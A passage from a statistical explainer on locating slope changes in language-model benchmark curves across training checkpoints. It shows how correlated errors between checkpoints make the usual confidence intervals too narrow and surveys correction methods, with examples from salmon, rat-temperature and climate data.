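In the 40-checkpoint example, with the first line estimated, the 95% interval for the onset had an upper limit of 69 billion tokens. By symmetry, the lower limit for the end is about 144 billion. So the slope had begun to change by 69 billion tokens and was still changing at 144 billion. If the large-sample theory is accurate, each of these two claims has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so both hold at least 95% of the time.

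The statement must also hold for the corners in the region. For the salmon, "beginning by 1986 and ending no earlier than 1998" describes the plateau, but the sharp break in 1993 contradicts it. Both are consistent with a weaker statement, that the decline had begun by about 1993 and the change of slope was not complete before then. For the runner, the gradual fits on the ridge start at about 3,350, while the possible corners run from 3,450 to 3,600. So the slope had begun to change by 3,600, and the change ended no earlier than 3,450. When corners are still possible, $x$ can be larger than $y$, as it is here.

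These statements are more useful for describing a finished run than for deciding when to start testing the next one. "Had begun by 69 billion tokens" gives the latest possible onset, but a developer who wants to test for a dangerous skill before it appears needs to know the earliest. With a plateau like the one in the salmon data, the region includes bends that begin at the first observation, so the data don't limit how early the onset can be.

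## Why scores from successive checkpoints are correlated

The standard errors in the 40-checkpoint example assume that the errors of different checkpoints are independent. But the errors of checkpoints from one run are correlated because they have common causes. The checkpoints all answer the same test questions and descend from the same initial weights, and each continues training from the weights of the one before.

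| Source of error | Checkpoints it affects together | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of test questions | All, in every run | Resample the questions |
| Seed and data order | All in one run | Train again with another seed |
| Slow drift of the weights | Long stretches of neighbours | Correlate the residuals |
| Jitter from recent batches | Close neighbours at most | Compare checkpoints a short distance apart |
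| Random choice of tokens in the answers | None | Test the same checkpoint again |
| Wrongly shaped curve | Stretches where the curve is too high or too low | Fit a more flexible curve |

### The same questions and the same seed

With 1,000 questions and a score of 30%, sampling the questions gives a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. Every checkpoint answers the same questions, so a set that happens to be easy raises the whole curve. If each checkpoint answered a fresh set, the curve would instead jump up and down by about 1.4 points.

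In Heineman and colleagues' ARC Challenge results, scores from late checkpoints had a standard deviation of only about 0.4 points, whereas the sampling error for the benchmark's roughly 1,200 test questions is about 1.4 points. The scores vary so little because the checkpoints mostly get the same questions right. The difference between the two figures implies that the checkpoints share roughly nine tenths of the sampling variance.

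*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from varying answers to a given question. A training curve shows only prediction noise. If a model gave the same answers at every checkpoint, its curve would be flat, but its score would still contain all the data noise.

Wang also compared many pairs of models on the same questions and found that, as a rule of thumb, the variance of the difference between two scores was about equal to the variance of one score. Independent errors would make it twice as large, so the rule implies a correlation of about .5 even between different models. The correlation from shared questions was stronger for two training runs that branched off from one checkpoint. On a set of 500 programming tasks, data noise in the difference between those runs was about a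 sixth of the prediction noise.

A shift that is the same at every checkpoint changes only the intercept $\beta_0$, so it doesn't move a bend or a corner, provided the researcher estimates the first line. It does move the point where the expected score crosses a given level. In the 40-checkpoint example, the expected score crosses 35% at 316 billion tokens. If the benchmark had 1,000 questions, the sampling of questions alone would give that crossing a 95% range of about 225 to 445 billion tokens, however many checkpoints the developers saved.

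But the shift is not quite constant. Suppose two checkpoints both score 30%, and 24% of the questions are right at both. The correlation between their sampling errors is

$$\frac{0.24 - 0.3^2}{0.3 \times 0.7} = 0.71$$

If the model had guessed at random at both checkpoints, it would have answered only 9% of the questions correctly both times, and the correlation would be zero. So when a model goes from guessing to answering correctly, its early and late sampling errors are largely unrelated. An unusual set of questions then changes the shape of the curve. If the set contains too many easy questions, for example, the score starts to rise too early, and the bend also moves earlier.

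With very small test sets, the part of the error that checkpoints don't share can also change their ranking. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent checkpoint that scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions but 55.6% on 500. The developers had been selecting checkpoints with such small tests, which favours checkpoints that scored well by chance.

The seed and the order of the training data also affect a whole run. To measure this, Heineman and colleagues trained 20 more one-billion-parameter models, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. They averaged the last scores of each run to remove most of the jitter, then calculated how much the averages differed between runs.

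They compared these differences with the scatter of scores at the last checkpoints in a single run, benchmark by benchmark. The R² was .82 for initial weights, .86 for data order, and .95 for the variation between checkpoints over the whole run. A benchmark that is noisy late in one run is therefore usually noisy between runs too, so a developer can identify noisy benchmarks without extra training runs. These R² values are calculated across benchmarks, so they don't show whether successive errors in a run are correlated. The late scatter of one run also leaves out that run's own seed effect if the effect is the same at all those checkpoints.

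A seed can also change when the rise happens. If one run in the example starts improving 0.05 decades (about 11%) earlier than the average run, all its scores on the straight slope are one point above the average curve. This difference is an error only if the confidence interval is for the training recipe rather than for that one run.

### Drift, jitter and misfit

The remaining errors change during the run. In *MaP*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) divide them into parameter instability, which comes from the random path of the weights, and evaluation instability, which comes from the measurement. They reduced the first by averaging the weights of the last five checkpoints. To reduce the second, they had the model answer each question 16 times and counted the question as solved if at least one answer was right.

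They measured stability by the rank correlation between score and training time, which is 1 if the score never falls. For their largest model, the average over four maths and coding benchmarks was .65. It rose to .73 with averaged weights, .72 with repeated answers, and .81 with both. Neither source of noise clearly dominates, although counting the best of 16 attempts also changes what the score measures.

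Scoring several answers to each problem reduces noise in the score, because a model that samples its tokens at random can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. This randomness is independent at each checkpoint, so it weakens the correlation between scores. On multiple-choice tests, developers often compare the probabilities the model gives to the options, which involves no random sampling.

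Even when a model's answers aren't random, its scores fluctuate as its weights change. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (Nishida, Isonuma and Oda, 2025) followed seven models with up to 13 billion parameters and found that the answers to many questions kept switching between right and wrong, even late in training. Over the last fifth of the largest model's checkpoints, the overall score had a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Averaging the weights of up to 20 neighbouring checkpoints reduced this only to about 0.4 points.

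Nishida and colleagues argue that averaging the weights has about the same effect as averaging the scores. If so, averaging five checkpoints with independent errors would already have brought the figure below 0.3. Correlated errors would explain the gap, but so would a score that was still rising, because averaging doesn't remove a trend.

When errors combine drift with fresh noise, they can stay correlated over many checkpoints, which is easy to miss. Suppose half of the error variance is fresh noise and half is drift, whose correlation is .9 between neighbouring checkpoints and shrinks by the same factor with each further step. The total errors then have a correlation of .45 between neighbouring checkpoints and .30 between checkpoints five steps apart. Someone who measured the .45 and assumed that the correlation shrinks by that factor at every step would expect .02 at five steps.

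Fitting the wrong curve also produces correlated residuals (the differences between the scores and the fitted curve). If the scores in the example follow a bent cable, a fitted broken stick is too low near the corner and at both ends, and too high in between. Even when the errors are independent, this misfit gives neighbouring residuals a correlation of about .1 if the errors are 1 point, and about .4 if they are 0.4 points. The correlation is higher when the scores are more precise because the misfit makes up a larger share of the residuals.

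### How far the independence assumption holds

In an appendix, Heineman and colleagues assume that the scores of successive checkpoints are independent and normally distributed. They use this assumption only to decide how many checkpoints they need to estimate the noise, and they support it by citing their own analysis of intermediate checkpoints. The assumption is reasonable for that purpose, because the checkpoints are 1,000 updates apart and come from the end of training, when most scores change slowly.

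They also tested their rule on 30 late checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model by comparing the standard deviation of random subsets with that of all 30. By their count, subsets of 20 gave an adequate estimate for 34 of 39 benchmarks. This test can't detect correlation between neighbouring checkpoints, because a random subset ignores their order.

Comparing the standard deviation of five random checkpoints with that of all 30 can reveal scores that are far from normally distributed, as it does for MMLU. For nearly all other individual benchmarks, the standard deviation of the five was less than twice the overall standard deviation in every draw. For MMLU, this was true in only 83% of draws. One extreme checkpoint among the 30 would explain that percentage, since five random checkpoints exclude it with probability 25/30, or about 83%.

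Correlation would also make the noise look smaller than it is. If neighbouring errors had a correlation of .8 that faded geometrically with distance, the standard deviation estimated from five successive checkpoints would typically be only about 60% of the true value. The five scores would be too high or too low together, and the scatter among them would not include that shared error.

*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open language model, uses the same approach to choose benchmarks, measuring noise on the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier model with 13 billion parameters. It drops BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because models kept switching between predicting the more common answer and the less common one. If 60% of the correct answers were "yes", the accuracy of a model that switched from always answering "yes" to always answering "no" would fall from 60% to 40%. The usual sampling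 formula doesn't allow for such a swing, because it treats the answers to different questions as independent.

In *MaP*, Wang and colleagues consider correlation explicitly. If $N$ checkpoints have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and an average pairwise correlation of $\bar\rho$, the variance of the average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\left[1 + (N-1)\bar\rho\right]$$

Averaging five checkpoints with $\bar\rho = 0.5$ reduces the variance to 60% of its original value instead of 20%. Wang and colleagues did not measure $\bar\rho$ in their own runs, but they argue that it is close to zero because their checkpoints are billions of tokens apart and theory predicts that the correlation between random disturbances of the weights decays exponentially during training.

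Exponential decay can be slow. In one experiment, the checkpoints were 12.5 billion tokens apart, or about 780 updates at a batch size of 16 million tokens. If each update removes 1% of an earlier disturbance, practically nothing is left by the next checkpoint, but if each removes 0.1%, the correlation between neighbouring checkpoints is .46.

The assumption that errors are independent is harder to defend during a transition than at the end of training. This is because the fitted curve is most likely to have the wrong shape where the slope changes, and differences in timing between runs show up while scores are rising.

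The correlation also depends on how far apart the checkpoints are. The 40 checkpoints in the example are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, so the first two are only 1.3 billion tokens apart and the last two are 111 billion apart. With batches of 16 million tokens, those gaps are about 80 and 7,000 updates. The early checkpoints, which determine the first line, could have strongly correlated errors even if the errors at the late checkpoints were independent.

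### Smoothing adds correlation

Researchers often smooth a curve before they plot or analyse it, which correlates the errors of nearby points. Heineman and colleagues plotted ARC Challenge scores as averages over 20 checkpoints. Two neighbouring averages share 19 of their 20 scores, so if the original scores have independent errors, the averages' errors have a correlation of 19/20. For averages $k$ checkpoints apart, the correlation is $1 - k/20$, which reaches zero at $k = 20$.

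An exponential moving average has the same effect. If each smoothed value is 90% of the previous one plus 10% of the new score, neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.9. If a bent cable is fitted to smoothed scores, the standard formulas give a very narrow interval, because the residuals are small and the formulas treat the smoothed values' errors as independent. Smoothing also rounds off a sharp corner, so the fitted bend will be too wide.

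Another objection to averaging scores, from Wang and colleagues, is that the average lags behind a model that is improving quickly. They prefer to average the checkpoints' weights and test the resulting model, which in their example scored higher than any of those checkpoints. But when the windows overlap, neighbouring averaged models share most of their checkpoints, so their errors will be correlated too.

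Correlated scores affect significance tests. *MaP* reports that on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, the combined method raised the rank correlation between score and training time from .13 to .49, with a p-value of .009. The usual test for a rank correlation assumes independent observations, so if the five-checkpoint windows overlapped, the true p-value is probably larger.

Removing a trend with a moving average can create a false negative correlation. Subtracting a centred five-point average from independent errors leaves residuals with a correlation of −.30 between neighbours, because each error also enters the averages for the points beside it. *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (Shoeb, Tanvin and colleagues, 2026) reports this false −.30 in a study of how an image classifier's losses on individual examples changed between passes through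 the training data. A better method gave about −.025.

### Checking the residuals

A plot of the residuals against training tokens is a simple first check for correlation. Independent errors change sign about every second checkpoint, while long stretches above or below zero suggest correlated errors or a fitted curve with the wrong shape. A lag plot, which *An introduction to Bootstrap for nuclear physics* (2018) demonstrates, shows each residual against the one before it. If the points cluster around the rising diagonal, neighbouring residuals are correlated.

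The strength of the correlation between neighbours is approximately

$$r_1 = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} e_i\, e_{i+1}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i^2}$$

where $e_i$ is the residual at checkpoint $i$. For independent errors, $r_1$ should lie within $\pm 1.96/\sqrt{n}$ about 95% of the time, a limit that *A Fully Convolutional Approach to Denoising 2D Correlation Spectra* (2026) uses to check whether only noise is left in its residuals. With 20 checkpoints the limit is ±.44, and with 40 it is ±.31.

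The test is weak for short runs. With 20 checkpoints, a true correlation of .5 would exceed the limit only about half the time, even if the researcher knew the true curve. Fitting the curve makes the correlation harder to detect, because a flexible curve follows some of the slow drift. With that many checkpoints and five fitted parameters, even independent errors leave residuals with an average $r_1$ of about −.2, so an estimate near zero is not evidence that the errors are independent.

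Any two rising series look correlated, so the trend has to be removed before measuring their correlation. For two quantities in the same run, *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (2026) removes a linear, quadratic or logarithmic trend from both, calculates the correlation within each run, and treats only whole runs as independent observations.

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published residual autocorrelations for the benchmark scores of a language model's checkpoints. The closest figures come from *NeurIPS 2025 E2LM Competition* (Yagoubi, Dahou and colleagues, 2025), which looked for benchmarks that give a clear signal early in training. It reports average autocorrelations of .93, .99 and .97 on a reworded version of MMLU for models with 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters. These figures mainly show that the scores rose smoothly, because they describe the raw scores rather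 than the residuals, and a straight line without noise would get 1.

The results for benchmarks without a clear trend are more informative. MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, had a signal quality of .116. Signal quality is the mean of a monotonicity score and the average absolute autocorrelation, so that average was at most .23. Errors on a flat curve may therefore be only weakly correlated overall, although averaging over many distances between checkpoints can hide a strong correlation between adjacent ones.

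Developers more often report how much a score changes from one checkpoint to the next. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a report on Portuguese language models, gives the mean absolute change and the ratio of the mean score to its standard deviation. On a flat curve with normally distributed errors, the mean absolute change is about $1.13\,\sigma\sqrt{1 - r_1}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $r_1$ is the correlation between successive scores, so a reader who has the mean absolute change and $\sigma$ can solve for $r_1$. On a rising curve, the trend inflates $\sigma$, which makes the estimate of $r_1$ too high.

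Researchers could calculate the missing autocorrelations from public models and data. *TrainSDC* (2026) used all 154 released checkpoints of Pythia-1B, enough to narrow the limit for $r_1$ to ±.16. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) selected 61 to 94 checkpoints from each of six open models.

The best data for measuring the correlation between successive checkpoints may be the public scores from Heineman and colleagues' 20 extra models, which cover about 3,200 intermediate checkpoints. Ten of those runs differ only in their initial weights, so a researcher could subtract the ten runs' average at each checkpoint from each run's score, instead of subtracting a fitted curve. This would remove the trend without assuming its shape, and would also remove any error the ten runs share because they were tested on the same questions.

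## What serial correlation does to the interval for the threshold

There are no published figures for the correlation between successive errors on a benchmark curve, but the effect of a given correlation on a confidence interval is easy to calculate. If neighbouring errors in a long series have a correlation of .8, a 95% interval that assumes independence contains the true value only about half the time.

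### What 100 correlated checkpoints are worth

In the simplest model of serial correlation, AR(1), each error is a fraction φ of the one before it plus fresh noise:

$$\varepsilon_i = \phi\,\varepsilon_{i-1} + \eta_i$$

Errors $k$ checkpoints apart then have a correlation of $\phi^k$. If $\phi = .8$, the correlation is .33 for errors five checkpoints apart and .11 for those ten apart.

Suppose the expected score is constant, and a researcher estimates it by averaging $n$ scores whose errors have variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of the average adds up the covariances of all pairs of errors:

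$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n^2} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \phi^{|i-j|}$$

For a checkpoint far from both ends of the series, the inner sum is $1 + 2(\phi + \phi^2 + \dots)$, which equals $(1+\phi)/(1-\phi)$. Nearly all checkpoints in a long series are of this kind, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y) \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{n} \cdot \frac{1+\phi}{1-\phi}$$

With independent errors, the variance would be $\sigma^2/n$. At $\phi = 0.8$ it is nine times as large, so 100 checkpoints give about the same variance as 11 independent ones. The equivalent number of independent checkpoints, $n(1-\phi)/(1+\phi)$, is called the effective sample size.

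The true standard error is therefore three times the one that the usual formula gives. An interval of 1.96 reported standard errors on either side extends only 0.65 true ones, and a normally distributed estimate falls that close to the true value 49% of the time. The same calculation for other values of φ gives this table:

| φ | True standard error divided by reported one | Effective observations per 100 checkpoints | True coverage of a 95% interval | True coverage of a 95% region for τ and γ |
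|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 100 | 95% | 95% |
| .2 | 1.2 | 67 | 89% | 86% |
| .5 | 1.7 | 33 | 74% | 63% |
| .8 | 3.0 | 11 | 49% | 28% |
| .9 | 4.4 | 5 | 35% | 15% |

The last column is for the bent cable's confidence region. Correlated errors multiply the typical profile deviance of the true parameter pair by $(1+\phi)/(1-\phi)$, but the cut-off stays at 5.99. Coverage falls faster than for a single interval because the region must contain the true values of two parameters at once.

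### The corner in the running example

In large samples, the same factor applies to the location of a kink. Kim, Oka and colleagues (2018), in *Inference Related to Common Breaks in a Multivariate System*, derived the distribution of the estimated dates at which a trend changes slope. The variance of a date depends on the long-run variance of the errors, which is $\sigma^2(1+\phi)/(1-\phi)$ for AR(1). For a single break in the middle of the range, the standard error becomes

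$$SE(\hat\tau) = \frac{4\sigma}{|\beta_2|\sqrt{n}} \sqrt{\frac{1+\phi}{1-\phi}}$$

With independent errors, the 40-checkpoint example gave an interval from 87 to 115 billion tokens for the corner. At φ = .8 the margin triples from 0.062 to 0.186 decades, so the interval runs from about 65 to 153 billion.

This is a large-sample approximation, and 40 checkpoints are too few for it to be accurate at this level of correlation. A direct calculation from the covariances of all 40 errors gives a margin only 1.7 times as large as under independence, and an interval from 78 to 128 billion tokens. Errors just before and after the corner are correlated, so they tend to shift both lines in the same direction and partly cancel in the gap between them. This cancellation matters less in a longer series. With φ still at .8, the margin is 2.4 times as large as under independence for 100 checkpoints and 2.9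 times as large for 400.

The two fitted lines also follow part of the slow drift, so the residuals in the example would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, compared with 1 point for the errors. A researcher who assumed independent errors would therefore typically report an interval of about 90 to 111 billion tokens. Such intervals contain the true corner a little less than 60% of the time.

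Simulations by Kim and colleagues show a similar loss of coverage. They generated pairs of series with 100 observations each and a kink in the middle, then tested at the 5% level whether the kinks were at their true dates. With φ = .7 and the smallest change of slope, a test that assumed independence rejected the true dates in 47% to 50% of the simulations, compared with the 59% predicted by the large-sample factor. With φ = .3, it rejected them in 17% to 18%, close to the predicted 20%. When the change of slope was three times as large, false rejections nearly disappeared, because the dates were whole periods and the estimate was usually exactly right with such a clear kink.

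Small changes also cause problems for methods that locate jumps. *Continuous Record Asymptotics for Change-Points Models* (2018) found that a standard large-sample interval for a break date contains the true date too rarely when the break is small.

Assuming independent errors can determine a study's conclusion. Kim and colleagues compared global temperature from 1900 to 1992 with the warming effect of greenhouse gases. The estimated change of slope came in 1963 for the gases and in 1985 for one of the temperature records. A test that assumed independent errors gave a p-value of .01 for the hypothesis that both changed in the same year, which suggests two separate events. Allowing for serial correlation raised the p-value to .11. The temperature record was so noisy that a 22-year gap between the estimates was compatible with a common date.

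### More checkpoints from the same run

A developer who has saved thousands of checkpoints can easily test more of them to try to narrow a wide interval. But the extra checkpoints lie between the existing ones, so neighbouring errors become more strongly correlated.

Suppose the correlation between the errors at two points in training is $e^{-s/\lambda}$, where $s$ is the distance between them and λ is the length over which the correlation fades. If $n$ checkpoints are evenly spaced over a stretch of length $T$, neighbours are $T/n$ apart and $\phi = e^{-T/(n\lambda)}$. Putting this into the formula for the effective sample size gives

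$$n_{eff} \approx n \tanh\left(\frac{T}{2n\lambda}\right) < \frac{T}{2\lambda}$$

The inequality holds because the hyperbolic tangent of a positive number is smaller than the number itself. The stretch therefore contains at most about $T/(2\lambda)$ effective observations, however many checkpoints it has. The usual formula still divides by $\sqrt{n}$, so the reported margin keeps shrinking as checkpoints are added.

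The next table shows what happens to the average of a flat stretch if the errors have a standard deviation of 1 point and φ = .8 with 100 checkpoints.

| Checkpoints tested | φ | Effective observations | Reported 95% margin (points) | True 95% margin (points) | True coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | .11 | 8.1 | ±0.62 | ±0.69 | 92% |
| 25 | .41 | 10.5 | ±0.39 | ±0.61 | 80% |
| 100 | .80 | 11.1 | ±0.20 | ±0.59 | 49% |
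| 400 | .95 | 11.2 | ±0.10 | ±0.59 | 26% |
| 1,000 | .98 | 11.2 | ±0.06 | ±0.59 | 16% |

Going from 25 checkpoints to 1,000 hardly improves the estimate, but it cuts the coverage of the reported interval from 80% to 16%.

Testing more checkpoints over the same range also does little to narrow the correct interval for the corner. With φ = .8 between neighbouring checkpoints, the correlation in the 40-checkpoint example fades over about 0.23 decades of training. Ten evenly spaced checkpoints would give a correct interval of 75 to 133 billion tokens, and 4,000 would narrow it only to about 78 to 128 billion. With 4,000 checkpoints, the usual formula, which assumes independent errors, would give 99 to 101 billion, and intervals that narrow would contain the true corner about 9% of the time.

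The limit also makes it harder to tell a gradual bend from a sharp break. With independent errors of 1 point, 90 checkpoints gave a 90% chance of ruling out a sharp break when the true bend ran from 32 to 316 billion tokens. With errors correlated as in this example, no number of checkpoints from the run would give that chance.

More checkpoints do average out fresh noise, such as randomness in sampled answers. If half of the error variance at 100 checkpoints were fresh noise and the other half drift with φ = .8, the 100 checkpoints would be worth about 20 independent observations. Testing every checkpoint in between would raise that only to about 22. A longer stretch of training raises the limit because $T$ grows. When estimating a corner, this helps only as long as the two lines stay straight.

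### Correlation that does not fade

If the correlation between errors is the same however far apart they are, a longer series doesn't help much either. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, studied a case of this kind, in which a model answers the same problem many times. If any two attempts at a problem have a correlation of ρ, the variance formula from *MaP* implies an effective sample size of

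$$n_{eff} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

The effective number of independent attempts per problem can never exceed $1/\rho$. In the worked example, ρ is about .5, so 256 attempts per problem are equivalent to about two independent ones. A confidence interval for the benchmark average that treats all 256 as independent is about eleven times too narrow. Estimates of ρ from published records of two Llama 3 models on two sets of maths problems, with 10,000 attempts per problem, ranged from .41 to .61. At those values, the 10,000 attempts are equivalent to between 1.6 and 2.5 independent ones.

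Attempts at the same problem are correlated because they share its difficulty, so a model that solves it once will probably solve it again. When Bay and Yearick compared separate sessions on the same problem, the remaining correlation was only about .0007. They therefore recommend using the computing budget for new problems rather than more attempts at the same ones.

The checkpoints of one run are similarly correlated because they all answer the same questions. If they share nine tenths of the sampling variance, as the figures from Heineman and colleagues implied for ARC Challenge, then any number of checkpoints will estimate the model's score on questions of that type no more precisely than about 1.1 independent tests would.

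An error common to all checkpoints doesn't move the corner, so it can make the usual interval for the corner's location too wide. Suppose a researcher sets σ to the standard error of each score, calculated from the number of questions. If the checkpoints share nine tenths of that variance, the interval will be about three times too wide.

### The haemorrhage study

Reynolds and Chiu compared the two kinds of interval on real data from 23 of their 38 bleeding rats, those for which they could fit a transition in body temperature. The median temperature drop across all the rats was only 0.8 °C, so the margin of error mattered.

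For each rat, the analysis first fitted a broken stick and a bent cable as if the errors were independent. The residuals were used to choose the order of the autoregression, which is the number of earlier errors that each error depends on directly. The analysis then estimated the curve and the correlation together. All 23 series had statistically significant correlation. The order was between 2 and 4 for 19 rats and between 5 and 7 for the other four, so an error could depend directly on errors up to almost two minutes earlier. Part of this correlation probably came from the recording software, which stored a moving average every 15 seconds.

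According to the abstract, assuming independence gave incorrect uncertainty estimates in all cases, and according to the discussion, such intervals are often misleadingly narrow. The bent cable results mostly fit this. Of the eleven rats with an interval from both methods, nine had a wider one when the model included correlation, and the median interval for the eleven roughly doubled in width. But for the broken stick, all 23 intervals became narrower, typically by more than half.

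This table shows five of the rats. Each cell gives the estimated transition time in minutes, with the width of the 95% interval in brackets.

| Rat | Bent cable, independent errors | Bent cable, correlated errors | Broken stick, independent errors | Broken stick, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.80 (0.69) | 14.80 (2.57) | 15.87 (1.23) | 24.25 (0.53) |
| 6 | 17.42 (0.73) | 17.60 (3.07) | 15.35 (1.66) | 15.00 (0.79) |
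| 11 | 12.41 (0.45) | 12.43 (1.41) | 15.63 (0.83) | 23.28 (0.39) |
| 8 | 6.25 (1.50) | 5.57 (0.82) | 6.19 (1.04) | 5.55 (0.47) |
| 22 | 11.00 (6.12) | 10.78 (2.61) | 11.60 (2.05) | 19.75 (0.37) |

The bent cable estimates changed by more than half a minute for only two of the eleven rats, and the largest change was 1.15 minutes. The theory predicts this when the curve has roughly the right shape, because correlated errors make the estimate less certain without biasing it. Rats 8 and 22, the only two whose bent cable intervals narrowed, have the narrowest bends, so their fitted cables are close to broken sticks.

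The broken stick estimates were much less stable. They moved by more than a minute in 16 of the 23 rats, and by more than four minutes in six. In 19 rats, the new estimate fell outside the old 95% interval. The new intervals were also implausibly narrow, and four were shorter than the 15 seconds between readings.

### A wrong curve can pass for correlation

Reynolds and Chiu noticed that with correlated errors, the broken stick had narrower intervals than the bent cable. They think this apparent precision is most likely an artefact of forcing a sharp corner onto a gradual change. But the broken stick had a sharp corner in the first fit too, so the corner alone can't explain why its intervals narrowed.

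A likely explanation is that when neighbouring errors are very strongly correlated, an autoregressive fit relies mainly on the changes from one reading to the next. A kink in the temperature is a jump in those changes, and jumps are much easier to locate than kinks. The stored temperatures were moving averages, so the changes contained little noise and the jump would have seemed clear.

The extra precision is real if the transition is abrupt, but a gradual transition has no jump to find. The broken stick then misses the data by similar amounts for many readings in a row, and the autoregressive terms account for most of this misfit as if it were drift. The data then constrain the corner only weakly, so it can end up wherever the changes between readings happen to shift most. For rats 2 and 11, whose corners moved by about eight minutes, the fitted bends are about 20 minutes wide.

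*Therapeutic hypothermia*, which analysed all 38 rats together, had the same trouble separating the curve from the serial correlation. With almost no prior restriction on φ, the estimate was .99. By the large-sample formula, 200 readings with that correlation are equivalent to one independent reading. Restricting φ more tightly also changed the fitted curves. The researchers gave up on estimating the correlation and reported results that assumed no serial correlation within each rat's record beyond what its own curve explained.

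Conversely, drift can look like a change in the trend. Romano, Rigaill and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise*, warn that methods that assume independent noise can find far too many changes. In global temperature, for example, the rate of warming clearly increased around 1974, and some researchers suspect a further surge since then. Grantham, Clarke and Shi (2026), in *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection*, report that the later surge is not statistically significant once the model includes AR(1) errors, with φ about .53, and that the surge would have to be at least 55% larger to be detectable. With φ at .53, the standard error of an average is 1.8 times what it would be if the errors were independent.

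A benchmark curve could mislead in the same way. If a run's scores drift upwards for ten checkpoints, a model that assumes independent errors may place a corner at the start of the drift, but a straight line may fit just as well as a bent one once the model allows for correlated errors.

Because a curved trend and correlated errors can produce similar data, the estimate of φ depends on the curve being fitted. *Autocovariance Estimation in the Presence of Changepoints* (2021) gives an extreme example, the ratio of annual rainfall in two Massachusetts cities, which appears to have jumped three times. The estimate of φ was .55 when the method ignored the jumps, .27 when it took their dates as known, and −.27 with a third method meant to be robust to jumps. A φ of .55 would make the interval for an average 1.8 times as wide as under independence, while −.27 would make it a quarter narrower. So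 for the same data, even whether assuming independence makes the interval too narrow or too wide depends on the method used to estimate φ.

Assuming independent errors usually makes intervals too narrow, because the errors usually drift and the curve has about the right shape. The assumption can do little harm if the interval is based on many separate series. *Therapeutic hypothermia* simulated 20 subjects with 150 readings each and φ = .7, then fitted a model that ignored the correlation. The 95% intervals for the population's average curve still contained the true values 92% to 97% of the time, because their width came mostly from differences between subjects. The intervals for the noise in a single subject's readings contained the true value only 2% to 4% of the time.

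Assuming strong correlation as a precaution can also cause problems. In simulations with independent noise, *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (2026) found that a detector built for correlated errors could become ineffective when the change was weak, though the mistaken assumption hardly mattered when the change was strong.

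## Ways to correct the interval, and where they fail

An analyst can correct an interval for serial correlation by modeling the correlation, by adjusting the standard error after an ordinary fit, or by resampling the data in a way that preserves it. Each method depends on how strong the correlation is and how quickly it fades, and 40 checkpoints from one run give only a rough idea of either.

### Fitting the curve and the correlation together

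Chiu and Lockhart extended bent cable regression to AR(p) errors, and Chiu's R package bentcableAR implements the method. The analyst first fits the curve assuming independent errors, then uses the residuals to choose p, as Reynolds and Chiu did in their rat study. A partial autocorrelation plot shows how strongly residuals $k$ steps apart are related after allowing for the ones in between, and p is the largest $k$ at which the relation is clearly not zero. The analyst then estimates the curve, the p coefficients and the noise variance together by conditional maximum likelihood.

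For p = 1, this last step multiplies the equation for the previous checkpoint by φ and subtracts it from the equation for the current one:

$$y_i - \phi y_{i-1} = \beta_0(1-\phi) + \beta_1(x_i - \phi x_{i-1}) + \beta_2\big(q(x_i) - \phi\, q(x_{i-1})\big) + \eta_i$$

Only the fresh noise $\eta_i$ remains as an error, so least squares works again. If φ is 0.8 and one score is 2 points above the curve, the model predicts that the next will be 1.6 points above it, and only the difference from that prediction counts as an error. The program searches for the curve and the φ that together minimize the sum of squared $\eta_i$. The method is called "conditional" because it takes the first p scores as given.

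In a short run, those first scores are worth keeping. The Prais–Winsten method keeps the first one by multiplying its equation by $\sqrt{1-\phi^2}$, which gives its error the same variance as the others. Ghosh and Maiti (2026), in *MSR-CP*, extended this to any p for a broken stick with a smoothed corner and applied it to monsoon rainfall in West Bengal. They fix the sharpness of the corner before estimating its location, so their interval leaves out the uncertainty about how gradual the change was. More seriously, their interval formula for independent errors treats the two lines as known and omits a factor of two, which for a sharp corner in the middle of the range gives a quarter of the correct standard error.

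The salmon series, with 21 observations, shows the problem of having too few data. The package's R Documentation suggests an autoregressive order p between 2 and 6 for the bent cable. The sum of squared errors falls from 8.68 with independent errors to 4.87 with p = 2 and 2.47 with p = 4. Part of that fall is expected, because with p = 4 the model fits nine coefficients to only 17 remaining observations. The default algorithm also failed to converge with p = 4, so the package switched to another. With p = 2, the best broken stick has a sum of 5.0, close to the bent cable's 4.87, so the data still don't distinguish a corner from a bend. A second corner location fits almost as well, with a sum of 5.1.

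Reynolds and Chiu cite a general recommendation of at least 50 observations for autoregressive models. Even that may be too few when the correlation is strong, because fitting a curve makes the estimate of φ too low. Suppose 40 checkpoints lie on a flat stretch with φ = .8. The estimate of φ would average just over .7, and a 95% interval for the expected score based on that value would contain the true score about 84% of the time. Fitting a bent cable makes this problem worse because it follows more of the drift than a flat line does.

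The model also assumes that the noise is stationary, meaning that it behaves the same way throughout. *Therapeutic hypothermia* states that its version of the bent cable is intended only for such noise. Training can violate this assumption, for instance when developers lower the learning rate and the weights fluctuate less.

The built-in interval in the *bentcableAR* package covers only the critical time point, and a score that is flat and then rises has no such point. Version 0.2 corrected an error in that interval (Chiu, 2022). For the onset, the analyst can use the earlier variance formula with a covariance matrix that allows for correlated errors. The package can also draw the profile deviance surface for AR(p) errors, which is safer when the surface has a ridge.

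### Checkpoints at uneven distances

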